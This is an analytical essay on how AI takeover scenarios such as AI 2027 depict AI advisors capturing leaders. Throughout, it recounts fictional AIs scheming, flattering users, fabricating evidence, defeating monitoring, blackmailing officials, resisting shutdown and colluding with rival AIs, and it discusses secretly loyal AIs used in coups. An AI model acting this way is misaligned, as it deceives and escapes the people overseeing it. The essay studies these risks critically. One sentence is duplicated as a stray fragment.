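# How AI takeover scenarios depict AI advisors capturing leaders

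## What takeover scenarios are and what capture by an AI advisor means

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI systems, or people using them, could gain lasting control over society. In several recent scenarios, a president, company head or minister starts consulting an AI system, finds its advice better than anyone else's, and brings it more and more questions. By the end, the AI in effect makes the decisions, though the leader still signs them. The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, in which much of the US government comes to depend on such a system.

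An AI advisor here means any AI system that a decision-maker consults on what to do, whether or not it can also act by itself. The advisor has captured a leader when the leader keeps the formal power to decide but the advisor in effect makes the decisions. Capture is harder to recognise than a coup because nothing changes on paper. One test is whether the leader would have accepted the opposite advice if the advisor had presented it as fluently and with as much supporting analysis. If so, across the decisions that matter, the leader is captured, even if all the advice so far has been good. This test is better than counting how often the leader accepts advice, since a finance minister might accept nineteen recommendations in twenty after checking them and finding them sound. Nobody can easily run the counterfactual test on a sitting government, which is one reason the subject relies so heavily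 on stories.

Courtiers have captured kings. An AI advisor differs because copies of one system can advise a whole cabinet at the same time, so a minister who asks a colleague for a second opinion may be asking someone who relies on the same system.

The stories use terms from AI safety research. A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its developers intended. A scheming AI also hides those aims and behaves well so that people will trust it with more power. In *AI 2027*, the fictional system Agent-3 is misaligned but not scheming. It flatters its users and covers up its failures because training rewarded whatever looked good, but it does not plot against the company that built it. Its successor, Agent-4, recognises that its aims conflict with the company's and tries to hide this. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

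Other terms concern how leaders come to trust the advisor. The advisor's track record is the past advice whose results its users could check. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given way. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Superpersuasion would be an ability to change minds far beyond that of the most persuasive humans. Scenarios that depend on it require much stronger assumptions than those in which the advisor is just useful for a long time.

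### Whose aims the advisor serves

A captured leader may be serving the AI's own aims, those of a hidden human master, or nobody's in particular.

Where the AI is scheming, the advisor serves its own aims. It gives good advice as long as doing so earns it more trust, and skews the advice when its own position is at stake. *AI 2027* suggests why training might produce such a system. Developers mostly reward success at difficult tasks, and outside a fairly narrow range of checkable claims, training rewards the appearance of honesty as much as honesty itself. The AI keeps whatever aims score best under those conditions. *AI 2027* acknowledges a lot of uncertainty here and notes that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals advanced AIs would acquire.

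An AI advisor with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but is disposed to serve one particular person or group. In this case, the AI may be doing exactly what someone trained it to do. For instance, the head of an AI company could arrange for the model to give rivals and officials advice that looks helpful but works to his advantage. A leader who takes that advice has lost control to another human, who is using the AI as a tool.

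In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence without any plot, through many separate decisions to rely on AI that were each sensible enough at the time. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that present incentives could lead to this without any single transformative advance in AI or overtly hostile systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI catastrophes, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single system responsible and no defining event.

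The three kinds of capture might look the same from outside, since in each the leader hardly ever overrules the AI, but an investigator would find the cause in different places. A scheming AI's aims are somewhere in the model, so tests and inspection of its internal workings could in principle expose them. A secret loyalty can also be traced through the training records and the people who had access to them. Gradual disempowerment involves no hidden aim, and a government that switched to another company's advisor would be just as dependent as before. The three can also combine. A government that has come to depend on its advisor for convenience is an easier target for an AI or an executive planning to capture it.

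### From Bostrom to *AI 2027*

Early accounts of AI takeover mostly described a sudden seizure of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer gradual accounts, counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) among the earlier, conventional ones. Before seizing control, however, Bostrom's AI prepares covertly, hiding how capable it has become and acting docile. He named social manipulation as one of the skills that would help it, for example in talking its keepers into giving it internet access. Good behaviour as a disguise and persuasion as a way out of confinement make up much of the later advisor stories. But Bostrom's AI has to win over its guards rather than heads of state, and he gives no dates for the events.

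*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) forecasts AI developments year by year. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that built on it, and so on to 2026. He complained that most stories work backwards from an ending the author has already chosen. He thought the "tales of doom" by the AI researcher Paul Christiano came close to what he wanted, except that they gave no dates, durations or numbers. No AI advises a president in Kokotajlo's story, and useful AI assistants arrive only in its last year. AI influences politics through the media instead. Companies and governments train models on readers' reactions to push opinion one way or another, and Western politics becomes gridlocked because politicians have absorbed the same material. Scott Alexander, a friend of Kokotajlo's and a co-author of *AI 2027*, later rated the forecast very highly in his blog post *Introducing AI 2027*.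 Kokotajlo had predicted US limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and an AI victory over humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, for 2025, but both came in late 2022. The predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened. That miss is awkward for anyone interested in captured leaders because it concerns AI's ability to change people's minds, although success at mass propaganda need not go with success at private advice.

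*AI 2027* continues the 2021 method past the point where Kokotajlo stopped. He worked with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Alexander rewrote the text for style. The team wrote the story period by period, then discarded it and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play the roles of governments, companies and AIs in a crisis.

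In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival by having its AIs do its AI research. By the autumn of 2027, some of its researchers suspect that one of these AIs, Agent-4, is working against them. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and its successor wins over the government. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using Agent-4 and builds a safer system. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. The slowdown ending was their best guess at how humans could stay in control from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in the notes that it was harder to write because it had to get to a good outcome from a bad position. How good that outcome is remains debatable. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing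 a 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the race ending as human extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

The scenario was unusually widely read for a work of its kind. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, whom Axios' *First look* (July 2026) also names as a reader. Within weeks of publication, the *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The Center for AI Safety recommended the scenario in full in its newsletter, where Katzke disagreed on one point, arguing that deterrence between states could play a larger part than the story allows. By July 2026 the nonprofit behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, had moved from forecasting to recommending policy and was calling for a delay of superintelligence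 until 2040. At least one person in the position of the story's leaders has therefore read what might happen to them, though the attention doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

### What kind of evidence a scenario is

A scenario reports no observations, so it is useful mostly because it forces its writers to decide how events would happen. Someone narrating a takeover month by month has to say which officials a superintelligence would speak to, what it would offer them, and why the people watching it would fail to notice. These details can be skipped by someone who says only that it "would find a way" to control a government. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote that he had to make a bunch of stuff up, and that the exercise made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

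Decisions of this kind expose assumptions that others can check. In *AI 2027*, the AIs stop reasoning in readable English around the spring of 2027 and switch to a denser internal code that humans cannot follow. *AI 2027* states that if this does not happen, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more hopeful. A reader who doubts the race ending can therefore watch for whether AIs make this switch.

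Writers can also change an assumption and see what follows. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the original scenario's dates but gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind and has Agent-4 resist its own shutdown. This resembles an experiment only in form, because several smaller assumptions also change, including how competent the US government is and how persuasive the AIs are, and the outcome is again what the writers think would happen. Writers can examine policy proposals in the same way, by spelling out how a proposal would play out in practice and seeing where it fails. Lawfare calls this "scenario scrutiny" in discussing the group's plan for a slowdown.

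Scenarios can mislead readers about probability. Suppose a story of capture has five steps: a company builds an AI that gives better advice than any human; the AI's aims differ from the intended ones; testing fails to reveal this; leaders bring the AI their most important decisions; and they follow its advice without checking it. If each step has a 70% chance, given that all the steps before it have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, even though each step is more likely than not. The result also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. It is about 33% if each step has an 80% chance and 3% if each has a 50% chance, and probably no one can tell whether their own confidence in one of these steps is nearer to 70% or to 80%.

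The words "given that all the steps before it have happened" are important because the steps are correlated. Officials who have failed to act on one warning will probably fail to act on the next, so someone who estimates each step in isolation and multiplies the estimates will tend to get too low a figure. But the names, votes and dates that make a scenario gripping also make it less likely, since each of them could turn out differently.

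The 17% would be the chance of that one path only. Gradual disempowerment requires no misaligned aims and no failed test. Without those two steps, the remaining three, still at 70% each, give 34%, although the figures would need fresh estimates for a different scenario. A low probability for one scenario is therefore weak evidence against capture in general.

Kokotajlo's team do not claim much certainty about their dates. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for AI to reach the general human level. Their median, the year by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was later because their forecast had a long tail of late dates. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, for example, was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the story. The AI Futures Project has since argued that the date matters less than the speed of progress,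 and that events would run much the same way in 2030 or 2035. If so, a later start would weaken the scenario only a little. Slower progress would weaken it more, because officials would have years to compare the advisor's promises with its results.

*AI 2027* extends measured trends in computing power and test scores up to the end of 2026. After that, AIs speed up the research itself, and the scenario comes with a warning that the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the one shown. A more serious warning covers events from October 2027 on, when the scenario becomes guesswork about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. *AI 2027* compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The capture of the government comes after that point, so it rests on this guesswork. But the leaders in the scenario are ordinary people,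 and researchers can already study how people respond to an advisor who is usually right.

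## AI 2027's race ending: an AI advisor wins over a government

In *AI 2027*, the President gets used to taking advice about AI from people who profit from it well before OpenBrain's AI begins to advise him. In February 2027, a staffer drafts him a memo on what to do about OpenBrain, with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the company. He defers to advisors from the tech industry, who tell him that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and he settles for extra security requirements in the company's defence contract.

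### The company's own advisor

OpenBrain's executives are the first to rely on the AI. In June 2027 about 250,000 copies of Agent-3 do most of the company's research, and most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. Over the next few months the executives also consult Agent-3 about running the company, including how to divide its resources and manage its relationship with the government. Their initial scepticism fades as Agent-3 keeps finding ways to be useful and builds a strong track record on short-term decisions.

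Agent-3's sycophancy limits how reliable its advice is. It passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can check the answers. On politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites unless it knows the user disagrees, and then it sides with the user. When OpenBrain's staff ask about the AI race, it tells them that there are theoretical worries about whether current safety methods will work on superintelligence, but that the methods seem to be working so far. The staff find this answer measured and sober. Executives can check only some of its advice on handling the government. They would soon find out whether a pitch to the Pentagon had worked, but if they asked whether the company should have made the pitch at all, Agent-3 would probably give them the answer they seemed to want.

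In August the President begins to have doubts. People have flattered and later betrayed him, as happens to all politicians, and he worries that the AIs may be doing something similar. He is right at least about the flattery. He wants to know whether the AIs are entirely on America's side and whether the military can safely build them into its command systems. The only answer he gets in the story comes from OpenBrain, the company that makes them, which says it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

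Officials also plan for an AI that turns against its makers. The intelligence agencies mostly fear that it would escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, and the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for the datacentres. The system could also work against an AI that stays where it is and makes itself useful, but only if someone wanted to use it.

### The memo and the vote

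Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The company's staff still have authority over the AIs but can barely follow their work. Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operation and handles its cybersecurity. It complies with OpenBrain's written rules for its behaviour only where it must, as a profit-minded chief executive does with regulations. It doesn't try to escape, because as long as it looks loyal the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor.

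Researchers then find several signs, none conclusive on its own, that Agent-4 is working against them, and they set out the case in an internal memo. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in their notes that such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed, so real researchers might be less lucky.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, whose article also cites tests showing that the AI is extremely persuasive. Congress issues subpoenas. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea when employees protest.

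The worried researchers tell the Committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise: give Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. The Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The slowdown ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way, a difference of two members.

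In *AI 2027*, no AI takes part in this debate. Ten people make the most important decision in the story, and their main reasons are that the evidence is doubtful and a competitor is close behind. Agent-4's absence is a little hard to believe, though. It already runs much of the company, and both factions presumably use it to prepare their arguments, so it could help one side slightly more than the other at fairly low risk. It may be much better at research than at office politics, or it may hold back because people are watching it. If it did slant the briefings, its capture of the Committee would begin in October, and the vote would be an early result.

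### From the Committee to the Cabinet

After the vote, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 continues designing Agent-5 and builds it around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that Agent-4 would do this so readily. An AI that cares about its own aims has much the same reason to fear its successor as OpenBrain has to fear Agent-4, and without strong guarantees it might quietly stall the work. The story depends on Agent-4 working out within weeks how to give an AI the goals its maker intends, which OpenBrain failed to do.

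OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. With access to the company's messages and email, Agent-5 becomes better at office politics than any group of humans. It can predict what evidence would make the Committee stop, and makes sure none appears. It also quickly supplies polished evidence that would make the Committee trust it more, and the monitoring that should expose this manipulation fails.

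*AI 2027* says that persuading the Committee isn't particularly difficult, because it decided "months ago" that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. But the Committee was formed only in October, so in November that decision is at most two months old, and Agent-5 is even newer. The members are relying on a few weeks without incident, most of them when a different AI was in use.

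Agent-5 shows the Committee what it could do with more autonomy. It could run power plants and datacentres more efficiently, develop very profitable products, help the military win the arms race with China, and lobby the US government on OpenBrain's behalf. The Committee, which includes government employees, is delighted with all of this, including the lobbying plan, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas.

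Meanwhile, China's leader, whose own safety researchers have frightened him, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he nods. Nothing in the story suggests that he has spoken to Agent-5 by this point, but it can influence him through the executives, who are listening to it.

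In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Special copies of it on secure machines handle classified questions. Agent-5 appears on video as a charismatic avatar and works like the best employee anyone has ever had, at 100 times the speed. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. *AI 2027* compares the prospect of losing it to having to work without a laptop while also being abandoned by one's best friend.

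Agent-5 slants its advice, for instance by playing down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. It also brokers favours, telling one official what a certain senator is interested in and suggesting that she might support the official's agenda if they worked with her. Unlike an ordinary advisor, Agent-5 talks to both sides of a bargain, so it can decide which bargains anyone hears about. Each official may judge every proposal carefully and still see only the ones that suit Agent-5.

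Some people refuse to use Agent-5. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that others call these people Luddites if their reasons are ideological and dinosaurs otherwise, and that rivals who use Agent-5 outcompete them. This process doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If the officials who consult Agent-5 win more budget fights and get more bills passed, the holdouts lose influence, and eventually most people in powerful positions consult it. This should happen slowly in politics, however, because although an official can lose a budget fight within weeks, members of the House face voters only every two years and senators every six.

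By this point Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup, but it prefers to wait because people could still probably shut it down if they tried. Humans also still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, since it would lose almost nothing of what it hopes to gain in space by waiting a few years. So it mostly keeps the rules, and does something like blackmailing a stubborn official only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. A few critics warn that it is gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI disasters that never came.

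### From trusted advice to takeover, 2028 to 2030

In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always give it. Government copies of Agent-5 manage job losses so well that people are happy for AI to replace them, and politicians who take its advice become unusually generous to the unemployed. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that this safety case is true. However, it doesn't show that Agent-5 is safe, because an AI can refuse to help terrorists while pursuing aims of its own.

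AI 2027 also sketches how people at this stage argue about whether to trust the AIs. A sceptic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of the assumptions look subtly flawed. Defenders reply that nobody claimed the cases were proofs, that the assumptions seem fine, and that the sceptic refuses to admit having been wrong. Even suspicious people often become more trusting after long conversations with Agent-5.

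Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using its AIs to build terrifying new weapons, and promises a defence within months. The generals put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. They and Agent-5 have already secretly agreed to support each other's interests against the humans. Both countries create special economic zones where AI does the planning and the government waives the usual rules. By the end of 2028, these zones produce a million new robots a month.

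In 2029 the two countries end the arms race with a deal that the AIs themselves proposed. Each will replace its AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to want both nations to flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. Gatlen thinks that cooperation between rival AIs would be difficult and probably infeasible, and if so, the deal is one of the less plausible parts of the story. Leaders keep their roles only for show. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. In early 2030, Consensus-1 runs out of room for its factories and easily gets permission to expand into areas where humans live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

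### Why the plot needs only ordinary lobbying

Many readers will doubt that an AI could win over a whole government. *AI 2027* discusses this in an appendix, which explicitly avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. It leaves open whether text on a screen could make a typical person betray their country. It also mentions the AI box experiment, a game in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to persuade the other to release it. Some of the people guarding the AI have lost, although they could win simply by refusing.

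In the story, Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying very well, and it has some advantages over human lobbyists. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. Many important people already believed the plausible case for trusting it, and it can produce arguments and evidence for that case very quickly. Leaders are also busy with other worries, such as the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. In its appendix, AI 2027 even claims that the plot would make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist.

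The claim mostly holds for persuasion. If Agent-5 were not exceptionally charming, cabinet members would probably spend less time with it in the evenings, but they would still bring it their work. Fewer sceptics would soften in 2028, but sceptics have little power by then. The Committee would be harder to win over in November, though a competent lobbyist could still do it with false evidence, provided nobody on the other side could tell it was false.

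AI 2027's race ending does not depend on superpersuasion, but it makes two other large assumptions. The AI must give better advice than every expert in government, and it must deceive the people checking its safety without ever getting caught. Both abilities are far beyond human level. The second is harder to accept, because the deception has to work every time anyone checks.

the harder one to grant, because it has to hold every time anyone looks.

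The timetable is another difficulty. A typical lobbyist needs years to earn a committee chair's confidence, but Agent-5 goes from its first use inside OpenBrain to daily conversations with the Cabinet in about a month. The officials who welcome it in December had read in October that its predecessor was extraordinarily persuasive and might be out of control. *AI 2027* does not explain what happened to the subpoenas, or why legislators who wanted to stop AI in the autumn are consulting it by Christmas. Good advice might explain such a reversal over two or three years, but a reversal in two months suggests that Agent-5 is much more persuasive than a lobbyist.

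### The last month of human control

The December 2027 chapter ends by saying that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Yet the same chapter says Agent-5 will be a trusted advisor to most senior officials "within a few months", which means some time in the first half of 2028. So humans apparently lose control before the advisor has finished winning over the government.

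The December date may follow the AI's abilities and have little to do with trust. In the scenario's table of milestones, artificial superintelligence arrives that month. But little changes physically between December and January. People can still cut the power, and the robot factories do not exist yet. According to a note to the 2028 chapter, some humans briefly remain better than Agent-5 at a few niche skills, because it has only a few months' experience of most professions.

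A better explanation is that only a few people could have stopped Agent-5, and it had already won them over. The Committee approved its autonomy in November, and the President turned down the pause that month. Most other senior officials had no direct say over whether the datacentres kept running. If so, the dates are consistent, but Agent-5 spent months advising the wider government after the outcome was largely settled.

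The qualifier "more or less" matters because a government has other ways of changing its mind. Congress could cut off money or pass a law in the spring of 2028, and another whistleblower could come forward. The race ending also skips over the November 2028 presidential election, in which voters could replace the official whose consent has mattered most. Agent-5 would have to keep its influence through a change of president, perhaps by advising both candidates. The claim about December is therefore probably too strong unless Agent-5 can already count on keeping all of these from changing the government's course.

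In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms puts the loss of control mostly in 2028 and adds that such a small gap hardly matters. He is right that it hardly matters to whether humanity survives, but it matters to the advisor's role, because those few months determine whether the officials' trust helps cause the loss of control or comes after it.

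### What the advice adds to control of the company

By December 2027 Agent-5 has in effect captured OpenBrain, and AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly seize power by force. The takeover therefore does not strictly depend on winning over the government, but that route is safer. OpenBrain can give Agent-5 computers and money, but an army, land and exemption from the law come from the generals and officials who follow its advice in 2028. The robots and weapons they approve finally make resistance hopeless.

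If every official had refused to talk to Agent-5 while OpenBrain went on using it, the company's executives could still have carried its arguments to the White House, as they did in November. But Agent-5 would have had less information about what officials were thinking, and it could not have arranged deals between them. Each request for weapons or special zones would have come from a company the public disliked and Congress was investigating. The takeover would probably have been slower and riskier for the AI, and people would have had more chances to stop it.

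If officials had depended on Agent-5 just as heavily but it had no aims of its own, there would have been no AI takeover. Agent-5's advice thus matters more to how the takeover ends than to how it begins. The takeover begins with a misaligned AI and the 6–4 vote, when most of the government had never used Agent-4.

Fear of China is a major factor at these turning points. It helps carry the October vote and defeat the offer of a pause, and in 2028 it persuades the generals. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that the scenario's audience broadly takes it as a warning about competition with China, and cites an interview with JD Vance. One interview is weak evidence about readers in general, but an official who read the story that way would learn the same argument its leaders use to justify continuing.

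The race ending also assumes that one company is far enough ahead for its AI to be the only advisor worth having. The AI Futures Project has since observed that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A Cabinet secretary with access to two or three comparable systems could ask each the same question, and Agent-5 would then have to account for the others' answers.

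## Obedient advisors and secretly loyal ones

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President also takes advice from an AI much cleverer than his staff, but this one has the aims its developers intended. After the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then isolate several earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same detailed questions about its past work. The versions' lies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

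Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that humans can read, so it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. Researchers read this reasoning to learn which training methods give an AI the intended aims and which only make it look good. In January 2028 they use what they learned to build Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-3 follows in February. Humans can't read its reasoning directly, but Safer-2 can. OpenBrain therefore has better grounds for trusting its advisor than the Committee has in the race ending, where it relies on a few weeks without an incident.

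### The President's three options

By February the head of OpenBrain runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in their notes that 400,000 copies are running at 75 times human speed. The copies keep finished reports ready on the 100 questions they think a leader is most likely to ask. If the leader asks something else, they can write a thoughtful report 100 times faster than his best analysts.

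When the two men ask what to do, Safer-3 describes three strategies. The US could do nothing and let China overtake it. It could race ahead and deploy superintelligence aggressively until it could defeat China or bring it down from within, risking a war that might become nuclear. Or it could make a deal that gave both sides most of what they want. The President talks to his advisors and the Committee, then chooses to race. The strategy's slogan, "We win, they lose", comes from the investor Marc Andreessen.

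Safer-3 probably prefers the deal. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it still sees some risk of losing control of its successors and thinks it could reduce that risk if it had more time. The President hears this advice and does something else, so he has not been captured in February. But Safer-3 has some influence just by writing the list. In December, diplomats had discussed a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate as separate options. On Safer-3's list, these could all fall under "a deal", and a President who only skims the headings sees one alternative to racing instead of three. Slanted lists are hard to spot because honest advisors have to shorten lists too.

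### The June 2028 summit

At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates get advice through earpieces from Safer-4, a superintelligence. The Chinese delegates have laptops connected to their own system, DeepCent-2. The humans follow the formalities, but the AIs steer the negotiations on both sides.

DeepCent-2 is misaligned. In January, China's leaders suspected that its predecessor was misaligned too, because they knew about Agent-4, but they had no time to start again. Hundreds of experts were offering quick ways to align an AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that in such a young field at least one expert will call almost anything safe. The leaders chose a method that everyone in the room thought was likely to work. By June, DeepCent-2 has proved its worth as a government advisor and produced a great deal of convincing evidence that it is trustworthy.

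The Americans tell them that it probably isn't. They offer to prove this if China hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick. The Americans then propose tests designed by Safer-4 that China can run in its own datacentres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The American diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security in those datacentres, and the conversation gets no further. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider whether the White House could convince China by submitting to a lie detector, but conclude that China wouldn't trust an American one and that a Chinese one might be sabotaged. By this point the Chinese leaders can't check their advisor without trusting some AI.

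In July, DeepCent-2, which doesn't care about China, secretly offers to let Safer-4 do more or less what it likes on Earth in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs also draft a public treaty under which both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which will also enforce the private bargain. DeepCent-2 tells its leaders only about the public treaty, but Safer-4 tells the White House everything. Around 2030, China's AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup removes the government.

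DeepCent-2 has clearly captured China's leaders, who approve a treaty without knowing what it is for. Safer-4 has not captured the American leaders, because they know the real terms and could refuse them. But an outside observer would see both delegations follow their AIs' suggestions and both governments accept a treaty that AIs wrote. The race ending has a very similar treaty, and even the name Consensus-1 is the same, but there the AIs have captured both governments.

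The White House can't see much more than an outsider could. DeepCent-2 makes its offer in a form it can easily deny, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest it might use hints that only another AI would understand. Officials would then have only Safer-4's word for what DeepCent-2 said. OpenBrain's researchers can't vouch for Safer-4 with much confidence either. By April they could no longer keep up with the AIs, which had written most of the safety case and the tests, and some staff begged for more time. Safer-4 turns out to be honest, but the people who follow its advice are taking a risk. Their risk is lower than China's mainly because the US spent months on AIs whose reasoning people could read.

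### The Committee's rules

Someone still has to decide what an obedient AI does. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's supply for AI from 20% to 50%. The shutdown also removes the rival American systems that an official might have consulted for a second opinion. In return, the heads of these companies join the Oversight Committee, which now consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

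The Committee requires all its members to approve any change to the written rules that the AIs follow, and it forbids the AIs to help anyone alter the goals of future AIs without approval. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that orders from the Committee override orders from the project's leaders. These rules should stop a chief executive from quietly telling the next model to obey him, but they don't prevent a change that suits the whole Committee.

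Members, their staff and their AI assistants can also read the logs of every conversation with the models, so if a member asked Safer-3 how to force out a colleague, that colleague could see the request. Consumers' conversations are exempt, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider harmless because the public has no access to the most powerful models. In May 2028, however, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman, and a member could presumably use it to plot against colleagues. The logs also protect members from each other much better than from the advisor, because people would need AIs to read the logs of hundreds of thousands of copies, and after the merger those AIs would probably come from the same project.

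Safer-3 also poses a problem for the 2028 election because it could be the best campaign advisor in the world. Some Committee members think the sitting government should be free to ask it which policies people want, since this would benefit the public too. Others point out that the same argument applies to the opposition. The Committee gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because it fears someone would otherwise go to the press. Equal access keeps the Committee from choosing the next president by giving only one campaign a superhuman strategist.

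However, the government has the AI's help in governing as well as in campaigning. The Vice President is far behind in March. Then the AIs negotiate the treaty with China, the public loves it, and by September he has a five-point lead. His opponent can get the same advice on how to handle a crisis but has no treaty to sign. The public version of Safer-4 also has instructions to improve people's feelings about AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that nobody tells the public about them. The Vice President is defending his administration's record on AI, so these hidden instructions probably help him with voters who consult Safer-4.

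Most of the Committee's members are unelected. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President talks vaguely about national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take control, but he replies that Congress would be too slow, and most people accept this. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the Committee ever gives up its power. It might do so if it were divided, since members who favoured democracy could turn to Congress and no faction would have all the AIs on its side. But some members are ambitious, and others may have done illegal things on their way up and fear that superintelligent investigators will find out. The AI could also offer them a way to stay in power with very little risk.

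In the otherwise hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, most people by 2029 have a superintelligent advisor on their phones that tries to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". The scenario doesn't list these topics. Kokotajlo and Lifland would count it as subverting democracy if the Committee permanently denied people access to honest AIs to hide how much power it had. If the Committee's power is one of the forbidden topics, the ending may already be close to subverting democracy by their standard.

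### Advice as a weapon

A few members of the Committee fantasise about taking over the world, and Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine how these members would justify it to themselves. An executive thinks he must act before the President makes the AIs loyal to himself. The President thinks it is crazy for an unelected chief executive to have so much power. Each man's fear gives him a reason to act first and lets him avoid seeing himself as a usurper.

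Someone in this position could keep the best advice for himself. A superintelligent AI might tell him which alliances to form, how to run his campaign and how to come out slightly ahead in every deal, while his competitors had only human advisors. They would lose without anyone having deceived them. More deviously, he could let them use the AI but have it sabotage their advice. If a senator asked how best to investigate the company, the AI might give her an accurate and well-argued memo that recommends a slow inquiry by a committee with few powers. She would have no reason to suspect it, since human experts sometimes recommend the same thing.

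Poisoned advice requires a secret loyalty, and a chief executive might be able to create one through his ordinary authority. If the written rules tell an AI to obey him, he can order it to make the next generation secretly obedient to him. *AI 2027* suggests that this would probably not be illegal, so training the first AI to follow the law might not prevent it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea to a military coup. The executive replaces his employees with obedient AIs and orders them to make future systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems then develop the military's AIs, which inherit the loyalty and eventually stage a coup, without the executive ever needing access to the military systems himself.

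The two methods also reinforce each other. In two examples from Forethought's summary of the report, the AI advises the usurper honestly. A chief executive with exclusive access to an AI's research and hacking skills could use them to hide a secret loyalty from everyone else. A head of state could ask for strategic advice on how to get loyal AIs into the armed forces and which systems would support him in a coup.

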